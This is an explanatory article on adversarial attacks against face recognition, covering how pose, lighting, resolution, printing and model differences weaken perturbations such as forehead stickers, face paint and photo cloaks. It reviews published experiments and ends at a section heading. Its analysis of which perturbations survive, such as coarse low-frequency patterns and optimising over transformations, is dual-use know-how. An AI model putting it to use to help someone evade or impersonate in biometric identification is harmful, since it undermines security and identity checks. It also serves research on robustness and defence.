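# Domain shift between attack and deployment images in face recognition: how pose, lighting and resolution weaken adversarial perturbations

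## Face recognition, adversarial perturbations and the shift between crafting and deployment images

Face recognition software compares images of faces and decides whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, and passport offices use it to catch people applying for a second document under another name. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a face image, or to the face itself before a camera photographs it, computed to make the comparison come out wrong. The attacker computes it from one set of pictures, the crafting images. The recognition system later receives another set, the deployment images, in which the face may be turned away, dimly lit or only a few dozen pixels wide. A difference between the distributions of two such sets is called domain shift, and it tends to weaken perturbations.

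In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) made forehead stickers meant to stop a recognition system from matching the wearer. They filmed each volunteer in a laboratory from 50 centimetres away. The volunteer sat still in normal light, facing the camera, with a happy, a sad, a neutral and an open-mouthed expression. The researchers took one frame from each clip, computed a sticker from the four frames and printed it 13 centimetres wide. Suppose a volunteer then wore the sticker down a corridor with a camera near the ceiling. The camera would film him from above as he walked under ceiling lights, and none of the four frames would match that angle or lighting.

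### From photo to decision

Most of a frame from the corridor camera is wall and floor. A face detector, usually a small separate neural network, finds the face and draws a box around it, and the system crops the frame to that box. The software then aligns the face by locating landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotating and scaling the crop until they sit at standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) cites a result in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a recognition model from Google, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of its errors.

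The system then resizes the crop to the recognition model's input size. This is commonly 112 by 112 pixels for ArcFace, which Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) call the most prevalent model in research on concealing faces in *Face De-Identification*. Zheng's sticker file is 900 pixels wide, so this step merges at least eight columns of the design into each column of the resized crop.

The recognition model turns the small square into an embedding, a vector of numbers. Its training has pushed the embeddings of one person's photos together and those of different people apart. To compare the new image (the probe) with a stored one (part of the gallery), the system takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings u and v:

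cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This similarity score runs from −1 to 1. In verification, the system makes one comparison to check a claimed identity. In identification, it compares the probe with everyone in the gallery to find the best match. Both tasks require setting a decision threshold, the score above which two images count as the same person.

The success of an attack depends a good deal on the match threshold. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) set theirs so that 5% of comparisons between different people would pass, which is looser than a bank or a phone would normally allow. With a stricter threshold, a person trying to avoid a match doesn't have to lower the similarity score as much. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) painted computed stripes and chevrons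 on 20 people's faces. Several participants reported that their phones would not unlock, although most of the research models in the study still recognised painted faces most of the time. The researchers suspect that the phones use a strict threshold, but they could not confirm this because they had no access to the phones' scores.

### What the attacker computes, and what the attacker knows

The man in the corridor is attempting dodging: he wants the system to miss a match with his own stored photo. Some papers call this evasion or obfuscation. Impersonation is the attempt to match a chosen other person, and it is generally harder. Zheng and colleagues write both as small variations on one formula. Let f be the recognition model, x a photo of the attacker, δ the sticker and a the reference photo. For dodging, a shows the attacker, and the computer looks for the δ that minimises

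(1 + cos(f(x + δ), f(a))) / 2.

For impersonation, the image a shows the person being impersonated, and the plus sign in front of the cosine becomes a minus. The "x + δ" is shorthand, since a sticker replaces the pixels beneath it and leaves the rest of the face unchanged. Attackers usually find δ by gradient descent. They compute how a slight change to each sticker pixel would affect the score, change all the sticker pixels a little in the direction that helps the attack, and repeat.

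With ArcFace as the model, neutral faces, normal light and a camera that moved only a few degrees, the stickers lowered the volunteers' average score against their own reference photos from 0.92 to 0.31. For impersonation, the average score against the chosen stranger rose from 0.09 to 0.30. The study reports scores rather than success rates so that the results don't depend on the choice of threshold. At an illustrative threshold of 0.4, nine of the ten wearers would evade recognition, going by each one's average score, but only two would pass as someone else.

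Gradient descent requires access to the model's internals, including its weights, which an attacker has only in a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and read the output, which may be a score or only a name. One option is then to query the model many times. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, started from a blank forehead patch, tried 32 random grey blobs at a time, kept whichever lowered ArcFace's similarity scores most, and repeated this for roughly 10,000 queries. The alternative is to optimize the pattern on models the attacker does have access to and hope that it also works on the target. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, did this with three public models, then displayed the result on a phone screen in front of a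 commercial camera whose software they knew nothing about.

### Three settings for the shift

A pattern on a real face goes through the most changes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, describe its path as virtual to real to virtual, because a file is made into an object and a camera turns the object back into a file. Both steps lose information. The loss in the first depends on the printer and on how well the paper or silk holds ink, and the loss in the second depends on distance, viewing angle, light and the camera's resolution. Wei and colleagues add that lens distortion, sensor noise, colour correction and compression inside the camera all alter the pattern before it reaches a recognition model. Projected patterns don't need a printer, but a projector's flicker can affect how much of the pattern the camera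 records. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) describes one remedy for changing light, which is to change the brightness randomly at every step of the optimisation. This is a simple case of expectation over transformation, which tunes a perturbation for its average effect over many sampled image changes.

In a digital attack, the attacker slightly alters the pixels of an image file without printing it. In two of the three attacks that Croft and colleagues ran, no pixel value changed by more than 8 levels out of 255. In much of the published work, the altered file reached the recognition model intact because the researchers began with faces that were already cropped, aligned and resized. But a working service does its own cropping and resizing, and a website may compress the upload first. Croft's group kept the ArcFace recognition model fixed and varied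 only how the image was prepared. Changing the face detector alone cut attack success by up to 78%.

Cloaking reverses the roles of the two images. A person alters their own photos before posting them, expecting that someone will collect them into a gallery and later compare them with new, unaltered pictures. Even if the cloaked file survives intact, the cloak can still fail, because the new picture did not exist when the person made the cloak. LowKey, one such tool, computes its changes by pushing a photo's embedding away from that of the unaltered original. Croft and colleagues measured how well this works against other photos of the same person. When crafting and testing used the same detector, an unaltered picture scored −0.58 against its own cloaked version and −0.25 on average against cloaked versions of nine other pictures of the same person. The raw scores make the cloak look less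 than half as strong across photos, but the two comparisons have different starting points. An uncloaked photo scores 1 against itself but only about 0.47 against other photos of the same person, judging by a run of another attack that had almost no effect. Both comparisons ended far below any plausible match threshold, at least for celebrity portraits and a model the attacker knew.

### Domain shift, model gap and fabrication error

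For any set of viewing conditions, let S be the attack success rate, the share of images taken under those conditions for which the attacker gets the intended decision. The loss from domain shift is then

S(crafting conditions) − S(deployment conditions),

with the same physical sticker, recognition model and threshold on both sides. If the man's sticker defeats the system in 90 of 100 photos taken the way he took his original four, and in 50 of 100 corridor frames, the shift has cost him 40 points. (Both numbers are invented.)

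The difference can also be negative. Without a sticker, one of Zheng's volunteers scored 0.83 against their reference photo with a neutral face and 0.66 with a sad one. With a sticker tuned only on the neutral expression, the scores were 0.50 and 0.29. The sticker appeared to work better on the sad expression, but 0.17 of the 0.21 gap between those two scores was already there without it. A corridor camera could likewise make the man's sticker look more effective than it is, by taking pictures too poor to match anybody. Tests therefore need a benign control, in which the same person is photographed under the same conditions without the perturbation.

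A loss can also come from the model gap, when the attacker tunes on one recognition model and the target runs another. This loss would remain even if every photo were identical. Zheng and colleagues tuned their impersonation stickers on ArcFace, where the average score rose by 0.21. On three other models it rose by between 0.08 and 0.12, though a given score may not mean the same thing on two models. Changing the model does not always weaken the attack. Kaznacheev and colleagues tuned their forehead patch on ArcFace, but when applied digitally it succeeded on 80.7% of image pairs with ArcFace and 86.4% with FaceNet. FaceNet seems to be sensitive to anything on the forehead, since pasting on a stranger's forehead without any optimisation succeeded on 68.2% of pairs with FaceNet and 5.7% with ArcFace.

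Fabrication error is the difference between the pattern in the file and the pattern on the face. For example, the printed red may be duller than the red on screen, or a painted stripe may be too wide. This error arises before any camera is involved, so it would weaken the sticker even in a perfect re-creation of the four original photos. Zheng and colleagues tried to correct for colour errors by printing a palette, photographing it and training a small network to predict how each digital colour would come out. In a trial with three people, this lowered the dodging scores from 0.29, 0.38 and 0.19 to 0.22, 0.32 and 0.16. The gain comes from correcting both the printer's and the camera's colour errors, because the photographed palette records both.

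Experiments often mix the effects of fabrication, capture and a change of recognition model. A printed sticker can reach a model only through a camera, so fabrication and capture occur together unless researchers deliberately separate them. An attacker facing a deployed product also seldom has its model. The better version of the phone-screen patches by Leonenkova and colleagues fooled a commercial camera in 56% of trials with five volunteers. That result is useful to owners of such a camera, but it combines the effects of the screen, the lens and an unknown recognition model. The study gives no success rate against the camera's own software under crafting conditions, so we can't calculate how much the screen and lens weakened the attack.

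Subtracting a physical success rate from a digital one can be a misleading way to measure how much an attack weakens in deployment. Kaznacheev and colleagues had ten people wear the printed patch on video, and indoors ArcFace misidentified 63.4% of frames, about 17 points below the digital figure of 80.7%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the digital one counts pairs of images whose score fell below a threshold, while the video one counts frames matched to the wrong identity in a database. The two tests also used different people's faces. For FaceNet, the same subtraction gives a gain of almost 6 points, which printing is unlikely to explain.

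With the best face-paint pattern from Borsukiewicz and colleagues, ten recognition models had a mean accuracy of 0.26 when an image generator drew it onto existing photos and 0.80 when people wore it in paint. Differences between models cannot explain this, because accuracy still rose from 0.50 to 0.91 on the one model used to tune the pattern. Fabrication error appears small in the group's own check, where slight digital changes to a pattern's colour, width and angle mostly moved accuracy by less than one percentage point and at most by about four. But those changes were tiny (no more than 4 colour levels out of 255), and painting by hand is surely less exact. Other possible causes include new faces, newly set thresholds and a change from photographs collected in the wild to sharp, evenly lit ones, with all the shots of any one person taken on the same day. The researchers attribute much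 of the pattern's loss of effect to these photographs making recognition easier, so that the paint pulled scores towards the threshold but often not past it. If they are right, better photographic conditions can weaken an attack, just as worse ones can.

A cleaner design changes the light while keeping the printed sticker and the model constant. Zheng and colleagues did this by filming each wearer with one sticker under three light levels and running all the videos through one model. A similar test for the man in the corridor would be to photograph him with the same printed sticker and bare-faced, both at his desk and under the ceiling camera, and run all the photos through one model with one threshold.

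## Why a perturbation weakens when the image changes

Gradient descent fits the man's sticker to his four crafting photos, so a pixel change that lowers the similarity score in those photos may not lower it in the corridor. A first-order approximation, which treats the score as a linear function of small pixel changes, helps separate the causes.

### The push on the score

Write s(x) for the similarity score between an image x and a fixed reference photo. Adding a small perturbation δ gives

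s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + ∇s(x)·δ.

The gradient ∇s(x) gives the rate at which the score changes with each pixel value. The dot product multiplies each rate by the perturbation's value at that pixel and sums the results.

Let T stand for whatever turns a crafting image into a deployment image. Cropping, resizing, blurring and dimming by a constant factor are all linear, meaning that each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones. A linear T acts on the face and the perturbation separately, so T(x + δ) = T(x) + T(δ), and the score becomes

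s(T(x + δ)) ≈ s(T(x)) + ∇s(T(x))·T(δ).

Here s(T(x)) is the score of the unperturbed face under the new conditions. The last term is the perturbation's own push on the score, which should be negative for dodging and positive for impersonation. Its size is

‖∇s(T(x))‖ × ‖T(δ)‖ × |cos φ|,

where φ is the angle between the transformed perturbation and the gradient at the new image.

Blur and downscaling reduce ‖T(δ)‖ by smoothing the pattern. A slightly different crop may leave the pattern at full strength but put it on the wrong pixels, so that a dark spot meant for an eyebrow lands on the eyelid. A new expression or light source can also change the gradient, so even a correctly placed spot may no longer lower the score. Misplacement and a changed gradient both bring cos φ closer to zero. The losses multiply. If T leaves the perturbation with 80% of its length, cos φ falls to 75% of its old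 value and the gradient keeps its length, then 60% of the push remains.

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, used the same decomposition to explain an experiment on photos of everyday objects. They computed the smallest perturbation that made a classifier mislabel each photo, then cropped the photo to the object and resized the crop to fill the classifier's input. With AlexNet, an early neural network for images, the perturbation reduced accuracy from 78% to below 1%, and cropping restored it to 78%. Clean photos with the same crop scored 82%, so the perturbation still lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Perturbations computed on the cropped photo reduced accuracy to 2%, but moving the crop slightly, so that background filled about 12% of it, raised accuracy to 77%.

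Luo and colleagues attribute the weakening to how classifiers are trained. A classifier trains on objects at many positions and scales, so it learns to recognise an object that has moved, but nothing in its training makes it respond the same way to a perturbation that has moved. This would also explain why Croft and colleagues cut attack success so sharply by changing only the face detector, since a new detector draws a different box, which shifts every pixel in the crop.

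### Why fine detail is fragile

Suppose a system halves an image's width and height by averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels. If a perturbation is a checkerboard of +8 and −8, every block contains two of each, and (8 − 8 − 8 + 8)/4 = 0, so the resize erases it. A perturbation that adds 8 to every pixel survives in full because every block of it averages to 8, although both perturbations change each original pixel by 8, up or down. Vertical stripes of +8 and −8, each two pixels wide, also survive in full if their edges line up with the blocks, but shifting them one pixel sideways makes every block average to 0.

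Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats across the image. Resizing acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps coarse patterns and weakens fine ones. *Unlearnable Faces* (Oh, Park and Lee, 2026) puts the cutoff at half the smaller of the input and output widths. For a large face shrunk to 112 pixels, a pattern can therefore repeat at most 56 times across the face. If the face was only 50 pixels wide in the photo, the limit is 25, and enlarging it to 112 pixels doesn't add the finer detail that the camera didn't record.

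Fine patterns also weaken more when they are moved. Suppose a perturbation shaped like a sine wave lines up perfectly with the gradient, then shifts sideways by d pixels while the gradient stays put. If the wave repeats every p pixels, its effect on the score is multiplied by cos(2πd/p). After a shift of 3 pixels, a wave that repeats every 60 pixels keeps 95% of its effect, one that repeats every 12 has no effect, and one that repeats every 6 pushes the score in the wrong direction at full strength.

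Oh and colleagues tested the frequency argument on faces, but their perturbations are meant to spoil photos as training data rather than to dodge recognition. A model trained on the perturbed photos should fail to recognise the same people in clean ones. The photos are still cropped and resized. When the researchers optimised the perturbation on the photo as posted, 33% of its energy (the sum of its squared pixel values) lay in frequencies that a resize could preserve. The share rose to 93% when they included the crop and resize in the optimisation.

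They then trained recognition models on photos of 50 people. With no protection, a model identified 71.1% of new pictures correctly. Ordinary perturbations spread over the whole photo only lowered accuracy to 70.3%, because cropping removed the part in the background and resizing removed most of the rest. Confining the perturbation to the face lowered accuracy to 25.4%. Accounting for the crop and resize when optimising the perturbation lowered it to 2.3%, about the level of random guessing.

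### Why attacks use fine detail anyway

Gradient descent keeps producing fine patterns, even though they are fragile, because image models use fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained object classifiers on pictures from which they had removed all coarse structure. The remaining detail was nearly invisible to people, but the classifiers still classified more than half the images correctly. An attacker who tunes a perturbation on a fixed image has no reason to avoid fine detail that works on that image.

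Blurring every image a system receives may not protect it. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations for classifiers with ordinary training contained more fine detail than natural images. But the same classifiers were sensitive to added patterns at nearly every frequency except the very lowest, so an attacker who expects blur can look for a coarser perturbation. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) reports that coarse perturbations defeated leading defences about as easily as they defeated undefended models. Limiting the attack to coarse patterns brought little advantage against undefended models, which suggests that coarse patterns help mostly by getting through the filter.

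The mix of frequencies in a perturbation also depends on the images and the model. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that perturbations of CIFAR-10 images were effective at both high and low frequencies, while on the larger Tiny ImageNet images most of the effect came from low frequencies. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concludes that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. The pixel example above therefore helps explain which patterns survive a resize, but we can't use it to predict which patterns an attacker will find.

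It seems that an attacker could build a perturbation against face recognition almost entirely from coarser patterns, which the model uses and JPEG compression largely spares. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) removed one frequency band at a time from portraits and checked how the recognition model responded. On a scale where higher numbers mean finer detail, bands 1 to 20 mattered most and bands 20 to 40 also contributed noticeably. JPEG compression mainly weakened perturbations above band 50.

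Some newer attacks do this by redrawing the face with an image generator. The perturbations in *Adv-TGD* (2026) have most of their energy at low and middle frequencies and alter features such as the jawline. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) reports only minor losses for similar edits after JPEG compression, resizing and reduced colour depth. This fits the frequency account, but such edits also differ from pixel noise in size and in how they are made, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

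How much of a perturbation survives compression depends on the method as well as the file size. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compressed attacked portraits to between 512 and 1,024 bytes using several methods. With conventional formats, tighter limits removed much more of the perturbation, and JPEG 2000 generally removed the most. With neural compressors, the byte limit made almost no difference, and one of them left more of the attack in place, on average, than any other method tested. A compressor trained to preserve identity may well also preserve some of the attacker's changes to it.

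### When the gradient changes

Even an intact, correctly positioned perturbation can become less effective when the image changes, because the gradient depends on the whole image. How quickly the gradient changes between images depends on the score's curvature, which is described by the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) measured the Hessian of object classifiers' training loss. Its eigenvalues, which give the curvature in different directions, were about ten times as large at adversarial images as at the originals. Where curvature is this high, even a small further change to the image can greatly change the gradient's direction.

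High curvature could explain why more careful optimisation sometimes produces a more fragile attack. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) measured the share of successful adversarial images that stopped working after a given image change. Perturbations made in a single gradient step survived most often, while those from an iterative method that steered the classifier towards its least likely label survived least often. None of the transformations destroyed every adversarial image. Many small steps can exploit features of the gradient that exist only at the exact image used to craft the attack. But a single-step attack typically changes every pixel by the full permitted amount, so its size may also help it survive.

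*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives better evidence that the gradient's local features matter. Its attack adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes a gradient for each copy and follows the average. Averaging tends to cancel out features that appear in only a few of the gradients. Its perturbations survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression better than ordinary ones, although noise was the only image change included in the optimisation.

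However, changing the image does not always weaken a perturbation. In *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, Tan, Cai and Asif (2024) made single perturbations that caused an object classifier to give one chosen wrong label at about half the original size, another at the original size and a third at 1.5 times that size. With the ResNet-50 classifier, these worked in 87%, 99% and nearly 100% of trials, respectively. In some of their other examples, the classifier labelled the image correctly at its original size and mislabelled it only after rescaling.

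This is possible because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, which the attacker can choose so that T(δ) lines up with a different gradient at each size. Ordinary perturbations weaken because the optimisation does not constrain ∇s(T(x))·T(δ), so nothing keeps the product large. Unlike the man in the corridor, Tan and colleagues worked with digital images and knew the transformations beforehand.

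### Limits of the linear picture

The first-order formula assumes a small perturbation. If a perturbation lowers a score of 0.62 by 0.30, the formula predicts that one six times as strong would lower it to −1.18, but a cosine cannot go below −1. In practice, the effect levels off. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the rectified linear unit, a common component of neural networks that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A larger perturbation switches more of these units off, and their output then stays at zero as the perturbation grows.

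Pixel saturation also weakens a perturbation. A pixel at 250 can rise by only 5 levels before reaching the maximum of 255, even if the perturbation was meant to add 8. If strong light drives both the skin and the printed pattern to 255, the pattern disappears from the image. This clipping is nonlinear, as is JPEG compression, which rounds values.

A sticker fits the assumption even less well. Inside its outline, δ is the difference between the printed colour and the skin beneath, which can easily exceed 100 levels. The sticker also hides part of the face, which can have an effect even without a precise pattern. This effect can vary greatly between models. In Kaznacheev and colleagues' test, a stranger's forehead often fooled FaceNet but rarely fooled ArcFace. Blur does little to reduce occlusion, because a blurred sticker still covers the forehead, but all the losses described above still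 apply to the computed pattern printed on it.

Turning the head isn't a linear change of the old image either. It hides one side of the nose and reveals the other, and no weighted sum of the old pixels can supply the newly visible skin. We can still apply the formula if we replace T(x) with the new photo and T(δ) with the sticker's new appearance, but we can no longer calculate them from the crafting image alone.

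In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tested large patterns on person detectors, which find people in a scene without identifying them. They built patches from small regions of uniform colour and adjusted both the colours and the borders during optimisation. On a scale where the detector scores 100 without a patch, it scored 92 with random pixels, 25 with an ordinary adversarial patch and 16 with their best one. Merging the colours of a finished patch into regions did not help, as the detector then scored 31. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions had little effect, so the attacker needs a pattern coarse enough to survive changes in the image but detailed enough to line up with the gradient.

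The researchers then showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures and moved the camera from 2 to 9 metres away. The patches' effect generally weakened with distance, as the frequency argument predicts, and the coarser patches worked better than the ordinary one at most distances. But the results fluctuated a lot, and the detector also became less confident about figures without a patch. Some effect remained at viewing angles of 45 degrees, where the patch looked narrow and badly warped.

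### How a threshold magnifies the loss

A decision threshold can make a modest loss of the perturbation's effect look like total failure. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the man's bare face scores 0.62 against his stored photo, the threshold is 0.40 and the sticker lowers the score by 0.30. His score falls to 0.32, and the system fails to match him. If only 60% of the effect survives in the corridor, the sticker lowers the score by 0.18, to 0.44, and the system recognises him. The score has to fall by 0.22 to reach the threshold, so the dodge fails if less than about 73% of the effect survives.

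Across many photos the drop is less abrupt, because the scores vary. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. With the full push, the average score is 0.32 and about 84% of photos fall below the threshold. With 60% of the push, the average is 0.44 and about 31% do, so losing 40% of the push removes nearly two thirds of the successes. If a stronger sticker had lowered the man's score by 0.60, then 60% of that push would still bring it down to 0.26. All his photos could still evade the system, and the success rate would not show the loss.

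When comparing experiments, it matters how far each perturbation exceeded the minimum needed to cause an error. Luo and colleagues began with the smallest perturbations that would cause an error, so almost any weakening was enough to restore the right answer. After the crop, one type of perturbation had to be about five times as large to cause an error again. If the response was roughly linear, about a fifth of the perturbation's effect had survived the crop, even though accuracy had recovered almost completely. With perturbations of a fixed size, just too small to see, cropping raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

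### Why dodging and impersonation respond differently

So far the man's score without the sticker has stayed at 0.62 in the corridor. A steep angle or a blurred frame would usually lower it, because recognition models match such pictures less reliably. If it falls to 0.55, the weakened sticker still takes off 0.18, leaving 0.37. He then avoids the match because the lower starting score makes up for the sticker's lost strength.

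Blur may make the attacker look less like himself, but there is no particular reason for it to make him look more like the target, so it doesn't help impersonation in the same way. An unrelated person might score 0.10 against the target's photo, and a sticker that adds 0.35 would raise this to 0.45, just enough for a match. At 60% of its strength, the sticker adds only 0.21, and the resulting score of 0.31 is too low.

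Zheng and colleagues tuned stickers only on a neutral face, then tested them with other expressions. One volunteer's sticker lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.50 with a neutral expression and from 0.79 to 0.47 with a sad one. The sticker's effect shrank by about a quarter, from 0.43 to 0.32, but the final score was slightly lower because the sad face started with a lower score. In an impersonation attempt by another volunteer, the sticker raised the score from 0.20 to 0.37 on a neutral face but only from 0.18 to 0.22 on a sad one. Two other impersonation pairs barely changed, so the sad expression did not weaken impersonation in general.

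Someone trying to dodge recognition can't count on poor images to help. When the first volunteer opened their mouth, the bare-faced score fell from 0.93 to 0.82, which should have made dodging easier. But the sticker now lowered the score by only 0.17, so the final score rose to 0.65. Domain shift hurts a dodge when it reduces the perturbation's effect by more than it reduces the genuine score.

A low match rate on degraded images can therefore come from the perturbation or from the degradation itself. *AEGIS* (2025), a method for disguising 3D face avatars, kept the share of successful verifications at or below 1.67% after JPEG compression, blur, downscaling and colour changes. That is a strong result for avoiding a match, although at the heaviest compression (JPEG quality 10) the degradation alone might prevent some matches.

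Impersonation and dodging also involve different reference photos, so success at one doesn't guarantee the other. Zhou (2024) points out in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that images which pass as the target on a black-box model often still match the attacker. With a threshold of 0.40, an image that scores 0.45 against the target and 0.50 against the attacker matches both, and a search for the best match would return the attacker. If a poor camera angle lowered both scores by 0.07, the image would match only the attacker.

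## Head pose

A head can rotate in three ways. Yaw is a turn to the left or right, pitch is a nod up or down, and roll is a tilt towards one shoulder. The image depends on the angle between the face and the camera, so a camera above a person has the same geometric effect as a lowered chin. If the camera is 1.2 metres above the eyes of a person facing straight ahead, the face appears at a pitch of about 17 degrees at a horizontal distance of 4 metres and 31 degrees at 2 metres.

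Roll weakens an adversarial sticker less than other head rotations do, because landmark alignment rotates the crop until the eyes are level, which almost exactly undoes the tilt. Object detectors don't align their input this way, but *AdvScene* (2026) found that roll still affected patches against them less than other changes of view, because the patch largely kept its shape and stayed on the same part of the object. Alignment doesn't correct a sticker that the wearer put on crooked, because the sticker stays tilted relative to the face.

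### What a turn does to the pattern

Alignment can't undo yaw or pitch, because it scales the picture's width and height together. At a yaw of 30 degrees, the distance between the eyes shrinks to 87% (cos 30°) of its frontal value, while the height from eyes to mouth stays about the same. Enlarging the picture to restore the eye spacing makes the face about 15% too tall. Turning the head also shifts parts of the face at different depths relative to each other. If the tip of the nose is 25 millimetres in front of the eyes, a 30-degree turn moves it about 12 millimetres sideways relative to them, so the parts of a pattern that spans the nose and brows no longer line up as they did in the crafting photo.

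The pattern also foreshortens. Its apparent width is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the direction its surface faces and the direction of the camera. A patch on the cheek might face 40 degrees sideways when the wearer looks straight ahead. After a turn of θ degrees away from the camera, its width relative to the frontal view is

cos(40° + θ) / cos 40°.

Suppose a patch on the cheek is angled 40 degrees from the camera when the head faces forward. Turning the cheek 30 degrees away from the camera reduces the patch's apparent width to cos 70° / cos 40°, or about 45% of its width in the frontal view. Turning it 30 degrees towards the camera increases the width to cos 10° / cos 40°, or about 129%. At 50 degrees away, the patch is edge-on and disappears, and the nose may hide part of it before that. A small patch in the middle of the forehead, facing straight ahead, keeps 87% of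 its width after a 30-degree turn in either direction.

Larger patterns curve around the head, so a turn distorts them unevenly. On a cylindrical forehead with a radius of 8 centimetres, the ends of a 13-centimetre sticker like those of Zheng and colleagues would face about 47 degrees to either side. A 20-degree turn would then narrow one end to 58% of its width in a frontal view and widen the other to 130%, while the middle would barely change. Rescaling the whole image by a single factor cannot correct both ends.

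### Stickers in five poses

Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020) report the fullest physical test of separate head poses in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*. Their method, FaceAdv, trains a neural network to design three small paper stickers that together cover less than a tenth of the face template. The stickers could go on any three of five positions, which were the two brow ridges, the bridge of the nose and the two folds that run from the nose to the corners of the mouth. The researchers tested all ten combinations on digital images and kept the best for each recognition model. These were the left brow, nose and left fold against ArcFace, both brows and the left fold against CosFace, and both brows and the nose against FaceNet.

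Ten student volunteers wore the stickers 50 centimetres from a webcam. They faced it and turned their heads 20 degrees left, right, up and down. Each recording lasted 20 seconds and gave about 110 frames. The attack was white-box. The system assigned each frame to one of 153 people (the ten volunteers and 143 celebrities), with no decision threshold. A dodge succeeded if the system identified the wearer as anyone else, and an impersonation succeeded if it identified the wearer as the chosen target, one of three celebrities.

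The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The paper's labels for left and right turns contradict each other, so the columns are labelled by whether the turn exposed or hid the left side of the face.

| Model and goal | Facing camera | Left side exposed | Left side hidden | Head raised | Head lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, dodging | 75.0 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 87.5 |
| CosFace, dodging | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
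| FaceNet, dodging | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ArcFace, impersonation | 4.2 | 29.2 | 0 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| CosFace, impersonation | 29.2 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 25.0 |
| FaceNet, impersonation | 54.2 | 29.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 45.8 |

Shen and colleagues attacked ArcFace with stickers on the left side of the face and the nose. Impersonation worked best, 29.17% of the time, when the head was turned to bring that side towards the camera, and never worked when the turn hid it. The researchers attribute the difference to how much of the stickers the camera could see. They describe 29.17% as their highest success rate on ArcFace, but dodging succeeded 87.5% of the time in the same pose.

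Their test of sticker size makes this explanation more plausible. In digital impersonation attacks on ArcFace, stickers 100 pixels wide succeeded 56.67% of the time, while stickers 80 pixels wide, with 64% of the area, succeeded 16.89% of the time. A cheek patch that faces 40 degrees sideways similarly keeps about 65% of its visible area when the head turns another 20 degrees away (cos 60° / cos 40°). The comparison is rough, because a turn squeezes the design in only one direction and also changes the face, but it shows that losing this much area can account for a large drop in success.

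The numbers of trials were small. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/8 for dodging and 1/24 for impersonation, which would be unlikely if successes were counted over thousands of frames. It seems that each recording counted as one success or failure, and that the results came from eight wearers rather than ten. If so, impersonation of ArcFace succeeded in 7 of 24 trials with the stickers exposed, 1 of 24 facing the camera and 0 of 24 with the stickers hidden. If the trials had been independent, a gap as wide as 7 against 1 would arise by chance about once in 20 comparisons, and 7 against 0 about once in 100. The evidence is weaker than that because the same people tried all three targets.

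FaceNet's results also fit the geometry. Its stickers were on both brows and the nose, so turning the head to either side foreshortened at least one of them, and impersonation worked best from the front. It also worked far better with the head lowered than with it raised, a position that tips the brows away from a level camera. CosFace's results fit less well. Two of its three stickers were on the brows, but its best result came with the head raised, with 3 more successes in 24 trials than the frontal pose.

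The study's dodging results reveal little about the effect of pose, because the stickers fooled CosFace and FaceNet in nearly every trial, which would hide a moderate loss of effect. The study also has no control without stickers for each pose. Some of the dodges with a turned head might therefore have succeeded without stickers, even though the system correctly identified at least 99% of the volunteers' bare faces in a general test.

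Shen and colleagues also varied distance and light with the volunteers facing the camera. Dodging ArcFace succeeded 87.5% of the time at 30 centimetres, 75% at 50 and 37.5% at 70, a larger change than any of the head turns produced. In dim light of 30 lux it succeeded 50% of the time, against 75% at both 130 and 250 lux. Dodging the other two models always worked. Impersonation of CosFace succeeded 29.2% of the time at every distance, and 29.2% or 33.3% at each light level. Impersonation of FaceNet varied more, from a peak of 54.2% under the default conditions to 33.3% at 70 centimetres and 29.2% in dim light. Impersonation of ArcFace never succeeded more than 8.3% of the time.

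Printing the stickers lowered the success rate more than most of these changes did. On frontal photos with the stickers added digitally, impersonation succeeded 63% of the time with ArcFace, 89% with CosFace and 95% with FaceNet. With printed stickers, the rates were 4%, 29% and 54%. For comparison, the researchers rebuilt an earlier method that makes patterned glasses. The printed glasses never achieved impersonation, even from the front.

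The images used to craft FaceAdv's stickers already included several head poses and distances. The differences in the table therefore mostly show that some poses remain harder than others even when the attacker has prepared for all of them. They are weak evidence of how well a sticker works at a pose it was not tuned for.

### A hat sticker tuned from the front

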